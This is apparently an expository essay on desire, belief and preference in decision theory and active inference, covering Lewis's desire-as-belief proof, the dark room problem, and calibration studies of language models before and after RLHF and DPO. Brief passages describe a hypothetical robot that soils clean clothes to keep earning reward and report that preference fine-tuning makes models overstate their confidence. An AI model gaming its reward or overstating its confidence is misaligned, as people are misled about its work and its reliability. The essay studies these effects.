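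Williams rebuilds the proof for this case by comparing an agent's actual beliefs with those the agent would have under the counterfactual supposition that $A$ is true. Supposing $A$ a second time changes nothing, so $A$ has the same causal value in both states. The thesis then gives $A^\circ$ the same probability in both. For an agent who knows the objective chances of events, $A$ and $A^\circ$ therefore have independent chances. Updating the chances on "$A$ or $A^\circ$" breaks this independence, just as it did for the beliefs in the table.

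The new proof assumes that chances can change in this way, and it fails for one formulation of causal decision theory, which Joyce favors and Williams criticizes on other grounds. So the causal reply is still open, but it depends on details of the theory that have little to do with desire.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis's proof may apply only to extremely idealized agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe. Either reply would limit what the proof shows about people, but both matter less for a simulated agent that stores its probabilities and values as explicit numbers.

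### Letting the meaning of "good" change

Lewis assumes that $A^\circ$ is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. If what "$A$ is good" means depends on the speaker's state of mind, much as what a sentence containing "I" means depends on who says it, then it can express a different proposition after each change of belief. The probability of that proposition can then continue to match the desirability of $A$.

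In the hiring example, the desirability stays at 0.5 after the colleague's news, so "hiring Meane is good" must now express a proposition with a probability of 0.5. The three remaining combinations each have a probability of one third, so no set of them has a probability of 0.5. An agent who also has beliefs about a fair coin could let the sentence mean "the coin will land heads." This would satisfy the equation, but the coin has nothing to do with whether hiring Meane is good. Lewis foresaw this move and objected that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory."

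Hájek and Pettit reply that some established theories of ethics tie the meaning of evaluative words to the speaker, for reasons unrelated to Lewis's proof. According to one kind of subjectivism, "$A$ is good" means that the speaker approves of $A$. According to some consequentialists, the right act is the one that maximizes the goodness the agent expects, so what is right depends on the agent's own probabilities. A well-known difficulty for subjectivism is that if one person calls a plan good and another denies it, each is reporting their own attitude, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think people who expect to share attitudes would still have a reason to discuss such differences.

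Piller reaches a similar view by comparing goodness with beliefs about one's own beliefs. Someone can be certain that their confidence in rain is one third, see dark clouds, and then be certain that it is one half. They were right both times, because their confidence changed. If the goodness of $A$ is the value the agent expects from $A$, new evidence can change it in the same way. Piller adds that something must be wrong with Lewis's proof, because it would also imply that a Humean cannot want what they correctly believe will best satisfy their own desires.

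These replies make the thesis consistent, but they also make $A^\circ$ partly a statement about the agent. An agent can't learn what to want by first finding out whether $A^\circ$ is true, because the truth of $A^\circ$ depends on what the agent expects or approves of.

In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. Campbell accepts Invariance and uses the desire-as-belief thesis to derive that the probability of $A^\circ$ must equal the probability that something good happens, given $A$. If so, $A^\circ$ is already conditional on $A$, and learning $A$ can't change its probability. On this view, Lewis was wrong to treat $A$ and $A^\circ$ as two overlapping regions, as the table does.

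However, an earlier result by Lewis is meant to show that no ordinary proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument against the thesis and that philosophers dispute the result. If the earlier result is correct, Campbell's answer to Lewis's later proof exposes the thesis to this one.

### Expecting goodness instead of believing in it

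Bradley and Stefánsson also object to the thesis on grounds that don't depend on learning. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. A third friend is 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, so the thesis sets the desirability of saving her at 0.95. Saving both should be about twice as desirable, but no probability can be 1.9. If six friends were in the water, saving all of them should be about six times as desirable as saving one, so one could be at most about 17% sure that saving any one of them would be good. The thesis wrongly equates how good an outcome is with how sure someone is that it is good. Piller draws the same distinction between being certain that a phone works half the time and thinking there is a 50% chance that it works perfectly.

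Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids both problems by saying that a rational agent wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. If $G_i$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$, then

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \, P(G_i \mid A).$$

A world in which one friend survives might be good to degree 0.5 and a world in which both survive to degree 1. The colleague's news about Meane also causes no trouble, because it doesn't change any probability conditional on the department hiring Meane. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's once each world has a degree of goodness. Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept Broome's formula while disagreeing about whether desires determine how good a world is.

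Campbell notes that Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal, like Broome, look for versions of anti-Humeanism that the proof doesn't affect. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's version is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that if desirability is measured from a moving zero, the degrees of goodness must also shift as the agent learns.

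If there are only two degrees, good and not good, Broome's formula becomes $V(A) = P(G \mid A)$, where $G$ says that something good happens. Lewis considered this equation and, as Campbell reports, called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic." It suggests how a single distribution could hold both beliefs and desires. The success variable in control as inference has the same role as $G$. Suppose a payoff of $x$ in the earlier gamble example counts as a success with probability $x/5$. The safe act, which pays 1, then succeeds 20% of the time, and the gamble, which pays 5 one time in ten, succeeds 10% of the time. The agent therefore chooses the safe act and still expects the gamble to win only 10% of the time.

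This avoids the earlier optimism because the agent computes how probable success is given each act, instead of assuming success. Someone also has to specify how probable success is in each fully described outcome. Those probabilities are the agent's values, and the distribution represents them as beliefs about one special variable, success.

### Preferences as log probabilities

Lewis's proof doesn't apply to active inference, because there an agent's preference for an outcome is the probability of that outcome, not the probability that it is good. Jeffrey's averaging rule provides another test. Friston and colleagues treat utilities as log probabilities. Suppose an agent had only one distribution and the desirability of every proposition were the natural logarithm of its probability. The numerical example below is invented, not taken from the debate about Lewis.

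An agent gives tea a probability of 0.2 and coffee 0.3, and it will get at most one of them:

| Proposition | Probability | Log probability | Desirability by Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Coffee | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Tea or coffee | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.37 |

The averaging rule weights tea at 40% and coffee at 60%, which gives "tea or coffee" a desirability of −1.37. But its log probability is −0.69, higher than that of either drink. An agent with these desirabilities would rather hear that it will get one of the two drinks than that it will get coffee, even though it prefers coffee to tea.

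A different formula wouldn't solve the problem. "Tea or coffee" is always more probable than either one alone, so any score that rises with probability will put it above both, but an average of their scores can't be above both. The most desirable proposition would be a tautology, which has a log probability of zero. Irrelevant details would also make an outcome less desirable. "Coffee, and a coin lands heads" is half as probable as "coffee," so its desirability would be 0.69 lower, even if the agent doesn't care about the coin.

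The problem disappears if only single, fully described outcomes get their values from log probabilities, and a second distribution does the averaging. With $T$ for the target distribution and $F$ for the forecast, as before,

$$V(A) = \sum_{o \in A} F(o \mid A)\, \log T(o).$$

If the target probabilities are 0.2 for tea and 0.3 for coffee, and the agent forecasts that both drinks are equally likely, "tea or coffee" has a desirability of −1.41. If the agent learns that the café has almost run out of coffee and now expects tea 90% of the time, the desirability falls to −1.57. Both values are between the desirability of tea and that of coffee, and the agent's taste hasn't changed. The designer still has to decide what counts as a single outcome, because splitting "coffee" by the result of a coin toss would again lower its value.

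This formula is the expected log preference. Risk also falls as outcomes become more varied, so it doesn't satisfy Jeffrey's rule. It is 1.61 for a plan that always leads to tea and 1.20 for one that always leads to coffee, but 0.71 for one that leads to each half the time.

Bradley and List note that, in the standard theory, an agent's desire for a single possible world doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Beliefs matter only for propositions that could come true in more than one way. This allows any values to go with any credences, a remark of Lewis's that Klein used against the optimistic theory. With separate distributions, a patient can learn that an illness is more likely than they thought and dislike it just as much. If the same distribution were both forecast and preference, raising the illness's probability from 1% to 10% would raise its desirability from −4.6 to −2.3.

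### Preferences do not reveal a unique belief

The ratio of two distributions can also define desirability. Suppose fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two replies from 20% and 30% to 40% and 15%. The ratios of new to old probability are 2 and 0.5. The replies' combined probability rises from 50% to 55%, a ratio of 1.1. This is the average that Jeffrey's rule requires, weighted by the old probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 ($0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5$). DPO's implicit reward is based on the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability.

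The same arithmetic shows why an agent's preferences may not reveal its beliefs. Jeffrey's theory uses a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker to derive probabilities and desirabilities from how an agent ranks propositions. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* (2020) that the ranking doesn't determine a single probability function. Hájek and Pettit likewise note that several pairs of probability and value functions can represent the same agent equally well.

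Here is a small invented example. Two people are waiting to hear about a job:

| Outcome | First person's probability | First person's desirability | Second person's probability | Second person's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent offer | 25% | 2 | 37.5% | 1.33 |
| Ordinary offer | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| No offer | 25% | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |

The second person is much more optimistic, but both rank every piece of news in the same order. For example, both are indifferent between learning that they have an ordinary offer and learning that they have either an excellent offer or none. The first person considers an excellent offer and no offer equally likely, so their average value is $(2 + 0)/2 = 1$. The second thinks an excellent offer is three times as likely as no offer but values it less, and also gets an average of 1.

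Multiplying each of the first person's probabilities by the outcome's desirability gives 50%, 50% and 0%, a distribution weighted toward good outcomes. The second person's probabilities are the average of this distribution and the first person's forecast. A mixture of belief and preference can therefore serve as the "belief" in another description of the same preferences, as long as the desirabilities change to compensate. *Probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "wiggle room" between probability and preference.

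This freedom exists only if desirability has an upper or lower bound, because otherwise any such mixture would give some proposition a negative probability. Desire as Belief meets this condition, since it requires desirabilities between 0 and 1. Hájek and Pettit point out that even if an agent satisfies the thesis under one description, it will violate the thesis under other, equally good descriptions.

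So although Lewis allows any values to be combined with any credences, an observer can't recover both from an agent's preferences alone, just as they can't recover a fine-tuned model's original forecast from its probabilities alone. The observer needs separate evidence about the beliefs, such as the probabilities each person states. The two forecasts also differ in accuracy. If a quarter of similar applicants get an excellent offer and a quarter get none, the first person is calibrated and the second is overconfident about good news.

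## The dark room problem

An agent that wants to be surprised as little as possible can go somewhere easy to predict instead of learning to predict better. In a dark, silent room every moment is like the last, so an agent that stayed there would almost never be wrong about what it would sense next. If animals act only to minimize surprise, they should look for such a room and stay in it until they starve. But animals play, explore and hunt, so either the theory is wrong or something in their predictions makes the room unattractive.

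Christopher Thornton, an information theorist, raised puzzles about Friston's theory in 2010, and Friston published a reply. They continued the argument with the philosopher Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), which is written as a conversation.

### Surprise relative to a model

Thornton starts from the fact that surprise depends on the observer's interpretation. Players all running around the edge of a pitch would surprise someone expecting a football match, but not someone expecting an athletics meeting. If the theory allows agents any interpretation, every behavior minimizes surprise under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition. If agents have no interpretation and only count how often each sensation occurs, their best policy is to go to the nearest dark room.

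Friston replies that a dark room makes sensations less varied, but not necessarily less surprising to a particular creature. A fan who finds the football ground empty receives very little stimulation but is still surprised. Similarly, a dark room surprises a creature whose body and brain lead it to expect a rich environment, so it leaves. Animals that have evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark. Friston admits that this is circular ("The tautology here is deliberate") and compares it to natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

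Thornton then imagines four robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, a robot that models only the statistics of images finds it ordinary and does nothing. A robot that understands football infers that a pink elephant is on the pitch and flees. Thornton could keep adding robots indefinitely, so the instruction to minimize surprise rules out very little. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Clark is not fully convinced, because many species share a woodland and each is adapted to it in its own way.

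Friston is right that surprise has to be relative to a model, which removes the paradox. But this doesn't explain where a creature's expectation of light and food comes from, or what would preserve it after a month in the dark. Friston says that evolution supplies such prior beliefs, and also that they are "updated and optimized" like the rest of the model. If the creature's own experience kept updating the expectation, the creature would come to expect darkness and no food.

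### Expecting food and warmth

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection against predictive processing, the family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to minimize prediction error. They reject the obvious reply that anyone in the room would get hungry and leave. They argue, following Klein, that hunger is highly predictable. A person lying there with their eyes shut could forecast steadily growing hunger, and then death, with hardly any error.

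Hunger therefore drives the person out only if they keep predicting that they will be fed. Sun and Firestone doubt that such predictions about oneself explain much, because one could be proposed for any behavior. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Similarly, the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained all behavior by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it, which Skinner explained by saying that they reinforce themselves.

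In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend the predictions as a kind of optimism. In one of their examples, which resembles Shea's case of low blood sugar, a body expects adequate glucose even during a famine. They describe this expectation as ingrained in low-level structures. Other optimistic predictions are more flexible. For example, patients who confidently expect relief from a placebo feel less pain, but if they expect too much, they are soon disappointed and become less confident. Van de Cruys and colleagues also suggest that depression may combine greater realism with less motivation, so they accept that an optimistic agent loses some accuracy.

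In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to the dark room. The room now meets every expectation about glucose and temperature, yet most people would still want to leave. A defender can add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes. But people differ in what they are optimistic about, and an ascetic might look forward to a day of solitary meditation instead of a feast. Sun and Firestone think this reply brings desires back under another name, because we have to know what a person wants to know which predictions are optimistic. Klein, whose objection to the optimistic theory concerned thirst, likewise notes that predictive processing has no desires, drives or reward signals.

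Sun and Firestone also give the example of a pessimistic prediction, in which someone going to a party predicts that they will drink too much, so they bring less cash and ask their friends to watch them. If people act to make their predictions true, this prediction should lead to more drinking. A defender could say that the forecast of drinking is an ordinary belief, and that a separate prediction of a sober evening drives action. That seems to be the right answer, but it requires two predictions about the same evening, with different probabilities and different roles.

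### Two ways to minimize prediction error

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "minimizing prediction error," which can describe two different algorithms. In the first, the agent translates what it wants into optimistic predictions, adjusts its other beliefs to fit the evidence, and then acts as it predicts it will. This is how Kulveit's tea drinker picks up the cup. Such an agent behaves just as it would if it handled its beliefs and wants separately, so using predictions for both is an implementation detail.

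In the second algorithm, the agent plans ahead and chooses actions to minimize later prediction error. It might read a textbook to improve its predictions, or lock itself in a dark room. The dark room is a problem for this algorithm, which is also much more complicated to build. Evidence that the brain moves the arm by predicting the movement supports the first algorithm but gives little support to the second.

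Optimism about food fits the first algorithm. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) defend a version of the second. Leaving the room increases prediction error for a while, but the agent learns about its surroundings and can predict them better afterwards. If the agent looks far ahead, the information term in expected free energy draws it to new experiences. Seth and colleagues say such models make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. They concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

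This reply assumes that the agent looks far enough ahead and still has something to learn. Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues never say whether the relevant period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also give the example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, despite having little time left to use any new knowledge.

Curiosity also makes an agent leave the dark room, but it doesn't give the agent a particular destination. Sajid and colleagues simulated a frozen lake as a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. Agents that sought information but had no preferences reached the Frisbee in about half the trials and fell into the hole in the rest. Both results were equally informative, because finding either the Frisbee or the hole revealed where the other was. Once such an agent knows the layout of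 the lake, it has no reason to go to any square.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox instead comes mainly from the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a model only has to produce good actions, it can predict light and food that aren't there, as the mountain car's model predicted helpful forces. This is a reasonable account of how a simple agent could work. But under this account, we can no longer read the model's probabilities as forecasts, so an agent that needs forecasts would have to get them elsewhere.

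### A room with two outcomes

An invented example shows what the replies depend on. An agent can observe only dark or light. If it stays in the room, it will certainly observe dark. If it leaves, it is equally likely to observe dark or light. The penalties are in nats, the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural.

| How the agent scores a plan | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Choice |
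|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal under its own forecast | 0 | 0.69 | Stay |
| Divergence from a preference of 10% dark, 90% light | 2.30 | 0.51 | Leave |
| Divergence from a preference of 95% dark, 5% light | 0.05 | 0.83 | Stay |

The first row is the dark room problem. The agent has no preferences, so the most predictable plan wins. The other rows use risk, the first term of expected free energy. In the second row, staying costs $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$, and leaving costs

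$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.51.$$

These numbers illustrate Friston's reply that the dark room, though perfectly predictable, is a poor match for what the agent "expects" in the sense of preferring. In the third row, the room and the forecasts are the same, but the agent has learned its preferences in the dark.

An agent could get from the second row to the third by ordinary learning. Suppose it learns preferences by counting observations, and starts as if it had already observed dark once and light nine times. Someone then locks it in the dark room. After 35 dark observations, its preference for dark is 36 out of 45, or 80%, and the two plans score the same. After 170, the preference is 95%, and the agent stays in the dark room even if the door is open again.

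Holding the original preference more firmly only delays this. If the agent started with 100 and 900 imaginary observations rather than 1 and 9, it would take 3,500 dark observations to reach 80% instead of 35. Curiosity doesn't help either. One observation with two possible results can provide at most 0.69 nats of information, and the table's figure of 0.83 for leaving already has that full amount subtracted. Without the subtraction, it would be 1.52.

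The appeal to the creature's own model therefore works only if something prevents ordinary learning from changing the preference distribution. Learning should still change the forecast, as it should for the agent that preferred red in a blue world. An agent locked in a dark room should expect darkness tomorrow and still prefer light.

Evolution could shield an animal's preferences from being changed by what it observes. *The Problems with Prediction* discusses prior beliefs that natural selection has built into a species, so that animals don't have to learn them from their surroundings. Selection changes these beliefs according to which animals survive and reproduce, and an animal that came to prefer an empty dark room would leave few descendants. The agent in the example instead changes its preferences according to what it sees most.

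The same work quotes a challenge from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. It suggests that a deeper expectation, of being fed or of acquiring resources, would make the person accept. This is plausible, but only if decades of poverty have not changed that deeper expectation.

Van de Cruys and colleagues are less strict about keeping goals fixed. They say that people learn their goals, partly by observing their own actions, and that a goal can turn into a belief. In their example, a child who sees herself as a math whiz discovers that she isn't that good at math and revises the expectation. That may be harmless, but a starving animal that revised its expectation of food in the same way would stop looking for food. Their theory therefore needs some predictions to be much better protected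 from revision than others. The deep-set bodily expectations they describe could be the protected ones, which would then function as desires.

### Agents that learn what to prefer

Sajid and colleagues built agents without this protection in another set of simulations on the small frozen lake. The agents learned preferences by counting outcomes, the method that Junker and colleagues criticize. The hole trapped an agent for the rest of the trial, so agents that fell in came to prefer it, while those that kept finding the Frisbee came to prefer the Frisbee. The researchers then let an agent learn about the lake as well, which made every square worth visiting for its novelty, and after five trials the agent went straight to the hole.

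Sajid and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. By their definition, an agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and maintains it, as an agent that hides in a hole does. This standard is coherent, but a dark-room agent would also meet it.

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tried the idea in larger worlds. They first trained each agent's model of the world and then froze it, so that only the preferences could change. The dark-and-light example calls for the reverse, since there the forecast should change with experience and the preference should stay fixed. The agents began with uniform preferences and updated them after every episode.

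On a 16-by-16 frozen lake that never changed, the agents stayed in a small patch and became more and more confident that they preferred it. When the researchers rearranged the lake every 20 steps, the agents explored much more, because they kept meeting new states and never settled on a clear preference. But when the lake changed at every step, the agents ignored the changes and went directly to one of two favorite places.

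The closest case to a dark room occurred in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and colored floor tiles. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there, even though the floor pattern kept changing. Sajid and colleagues explain that the preference for grey built up quickly and that the room offered few other states. They ran only three agents in this room, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common the result would be.

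The agents on the lake did keep exploring when the researchers deleted all preferences except those from the last five episodes, because the agents never became confident enough to settle down. Forgetting prevents bad preferences from becoming permanent, but it would also prevent good ones from doing so. Sajid and colleagues advise against using learned preferences where a designer needs control, as in self-driving vehicles, unless someone supervises the agent while it acquires precise preferences.

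None of these agents started with a strong preference that experience then weakened, so the simulations can't show how fast a preference for light would weaken. They do confirm that such an agent can end up preferring a hole or a blank wall, even when it is curious.

A preference protected from drift can still be a bad one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that gets a high internal reward for washing dirty clothes, so it might deliberately soil clean ones to keep washing. The paper calls such a high-reward state the agent's own "dark room." The robot's goal never changes in this example, but the designer chose the wrong goal.

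### Repetitive text

Language models show something loosely similar. If the software running a base model always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the model often repeats the same phrase or sentence, especially if it is small. Each repetition becomes part of the text the model is continuing and makes another repetition more probable. The text soon has very low surprisal but adds nothing new. Human writers, by contrast, regularly choose words that are not the most predictable ones.

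A language model that repeats itself resembles the agents that learned from their own behavior, since in both cases past output makes similar output more likely. But the model isn't planning to reach text that is easy to predict, and its weights don't change as it writes. The repetition comes from the rule for choosing tokens, and returning to random sampling often stops it.

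## Calibration before and after preference fine-tuning

In an earlier example, fine-tuning a calibrated model on an accurate reward raised the probability of its leading answer from 70% to 99%, although the answer was right no more often than before. Real training only approximates that calculation, so researchers have to measure the effect. The best test is to ask one model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Several groups have done this, but they use "confidence" for three different quantities, and fine-tuning doesn't affect them all equally.

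### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives an answer letter, the confidence it states in words, or how often it gives the same answer across repeated samples. For the third measure, they ask an open question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share. If 40 of 50 answers to a question about Australia's capital are some version of "Canberra," the confidence is 80%.

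Most studies of fine-tuning measure token probabilities or sampled answers, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that most users see only the written text.

### The probability of an answer letter

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt included the lettered options. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But calibration depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above," the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Versions of the models fine-tuned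 with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an ECE of 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the post-trained model on part of MMLU. This comparison includes the probabilities of all four answer letters, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it would if only the chosen letter were counted. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter 95% but is right 75% of the time. It is 20 points too high on that letter and 20 points too low on the other three combined, so the average gap per letter is 10 points.

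In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied calibration during both pretraining and later fine-tuning. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they found that larger base models can be better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

AI companies have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer evidence therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 11 to 24 points for post-trained Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU, counting only the chosen letter. The paper describes the base versions as well calibrated. Xiao and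 colleagues found an ECE of 16 to 20 points for three models trained with DPO, on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. They chose these models for their poor calibration, so the figures aren't typical.

### What one temperature can repair

A simple adjustment can show what kind of damage fine-tuning has done. Temperature scaling replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

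where $T$ is a single number, the temperature, that researchers fit on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. With two options and $T = 2.5$, for example, 97% becomes 80%. The most probable answer always stays the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that people more often use temperature to control how varied a model's text is. Raising the temperature for this purpose makes the model choose unlikely answers more often, which can lower accuracy. Temperature scaling for calibration changes only how one reads the probabilities.

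Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three tests. The fine-tuned models must therefore still have given higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be right, and fine-tuning had mostly exaggerated the differences between those probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues cite a similar result for gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

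The formula for $\pi^*$ explains why this can happen. Take questions with two possible answers, a calibrated starting model, $\beta = 0.1$, and rewards equal to each answer's chance of being correct:

| Leading answer's chance of being right | Its probability after fine-tuning | After temperature scaling with $T = 5.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 70% | 99% | 71% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86% |

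One temperature recovers all three forecasts to within 4 points because the reward was higher for the answers the model already found more likely, and by a wider margin when the model was more confident. If raters instead prefer the less likely answer, as in the example where its probability rose from 30% to 54%, no temperature can bring it back to 30%, because temperature scaling can't change which answer is more likely.

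A single temperature also can't correct the probabilities if fine-tuning sharpens some subjects more than others. Suppose a model gives 95% to all its answers in history and medicine, but is right 90% of the time in history and 60% in medicine. Temperature scaling changes every 95% to the same new number. If the two subjects have equally many questions, changing it to 75% gives an ECE of zero, but the model is then underconfident about history and overconfident about medicine. So a low ECE after temperature scaling is good evidence that fine-tuning preserved the ranking only if the rescaled probabilities still vary and match accuracy across their range.

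In the open models, one temperature removed most of the error in some cases and only about half in others:

| Post-trained model | Tested by | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Luo and colleagues | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Luo and colleagues | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Luo and colleagues | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | Xiao and colleagues | 19.5 | 11.3 |
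| Olmo 2 7B | Xiao and colleagues | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Xiao and colleagues | 20.1 | 8.0 |

Elsewhere, Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 23.8 points for the Qwen model before scaling. The Gemma figure is identical, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Xiao and colleagues may have found smaller improvements in calibration because one temperature had to fit three different exams. When they applied the fitted temperatures to a fourth exam, the Olmo model's ECE fell only from 13.3 to 11.6 points. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. Its method predicts a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by at least 10% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

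Extreme confidence also limits what recalibration can do. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o. Temperature scaling leaves a recorded confidence of 1.0 unchanged, and no other adjustment based on that number alone can tell those answers apart. A correction could still lower all of them to their average accuracy, which would improve the ECE without showing which ones are wrong.

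### How often sampled answers agree

Only multiple-choice questions have answer letters whose probabilities can be measured. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended trivia and mathematics questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right. They ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters.

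Nearly all base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models weren't, and most of those were overconfident.

Base models lost this calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave other answers. If 30 of 50 attempts agree on an answer that is nearly certain to be right, the confidence, measured as the share of attempts that agree, is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but overconfident on harder competition problems. The finding that base models are calibrated therefore applies mainly to direct answers.

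Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which had been through RLHF. They sampled 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from two collections and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In one condition, all 12 answers came from a single wording of the question. In another, two answers came from each of six paraphrases.

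The score reported as calibration is AUROC, which measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Exaggerating all the confidence values without changing their order leaves the score unchanged.

| Questions | Wording | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
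| TriviaQA | One wording | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| TriviaQA | Six paraphrases | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | One wording | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Natural Questions | Six paraphrases | 77.9% | 73.1% |

When each question was asked with only one wording, the chat model ranked its answers 8 to 10 points worse than the base model did. Paraphrasing the questions closed about half the gap but hardly changed the base model's score. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may make a model depend too much on the exact words of a question.

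This looks like damage that adjusting the temperature could not repair, but sharpening might account for some of it. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 99% on one question and 99.9% on another. The probabilities rank the two questions correctly, but all 12 sampled answers will usually agree on both, so the samples can't rank them. Paraphrases could help by producing some disagreement. Separating this effect from a real loss of ranking would require many more samples or the exact probabilities.

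### Confidence stated in words

Stated confidence is harder to compare before and after fine-tuning, because a base model may continue the text instead of answering when asked how confident it is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore compare instruction-tuned models with versions of them that had further reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence in their answers.

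Reward models can penalize hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatically confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. People in the same study relied on plain and emphatic answers almost 90% of the time, but on hedged ones only about 10%. Training on such a reward would discourage hedging, whether or not it was warranted. Even when sampled at the maximum temperature, the language models tested still used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

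However, stated confidence isn't always worse calibrated than letter probabilities. When Luo and colleagues asked their models to state a confidence, the ECE was 13.2 points for Llama, 15.3 for Qwen and 18.4 for Gemma. This was worse than the ECE of the letter probabilities for Llama, but better for Qwen and Gemma. So you can't tell from a large error in a fine-tuned model's token probabilities how far to trust the confidence it states.

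*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows that stated confidence can be wrong in a way that temperature scaling can't fix. When GPT-5-mini judged how much dominance a text expressed, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 62 points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 35 points, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.5. Platt scaling can shift all confidences up or down, while temperature scaling only moves them toward or away from 50%, so it can't bring a stated confidence of 80% below 50% even if the model is right 20% of the time.

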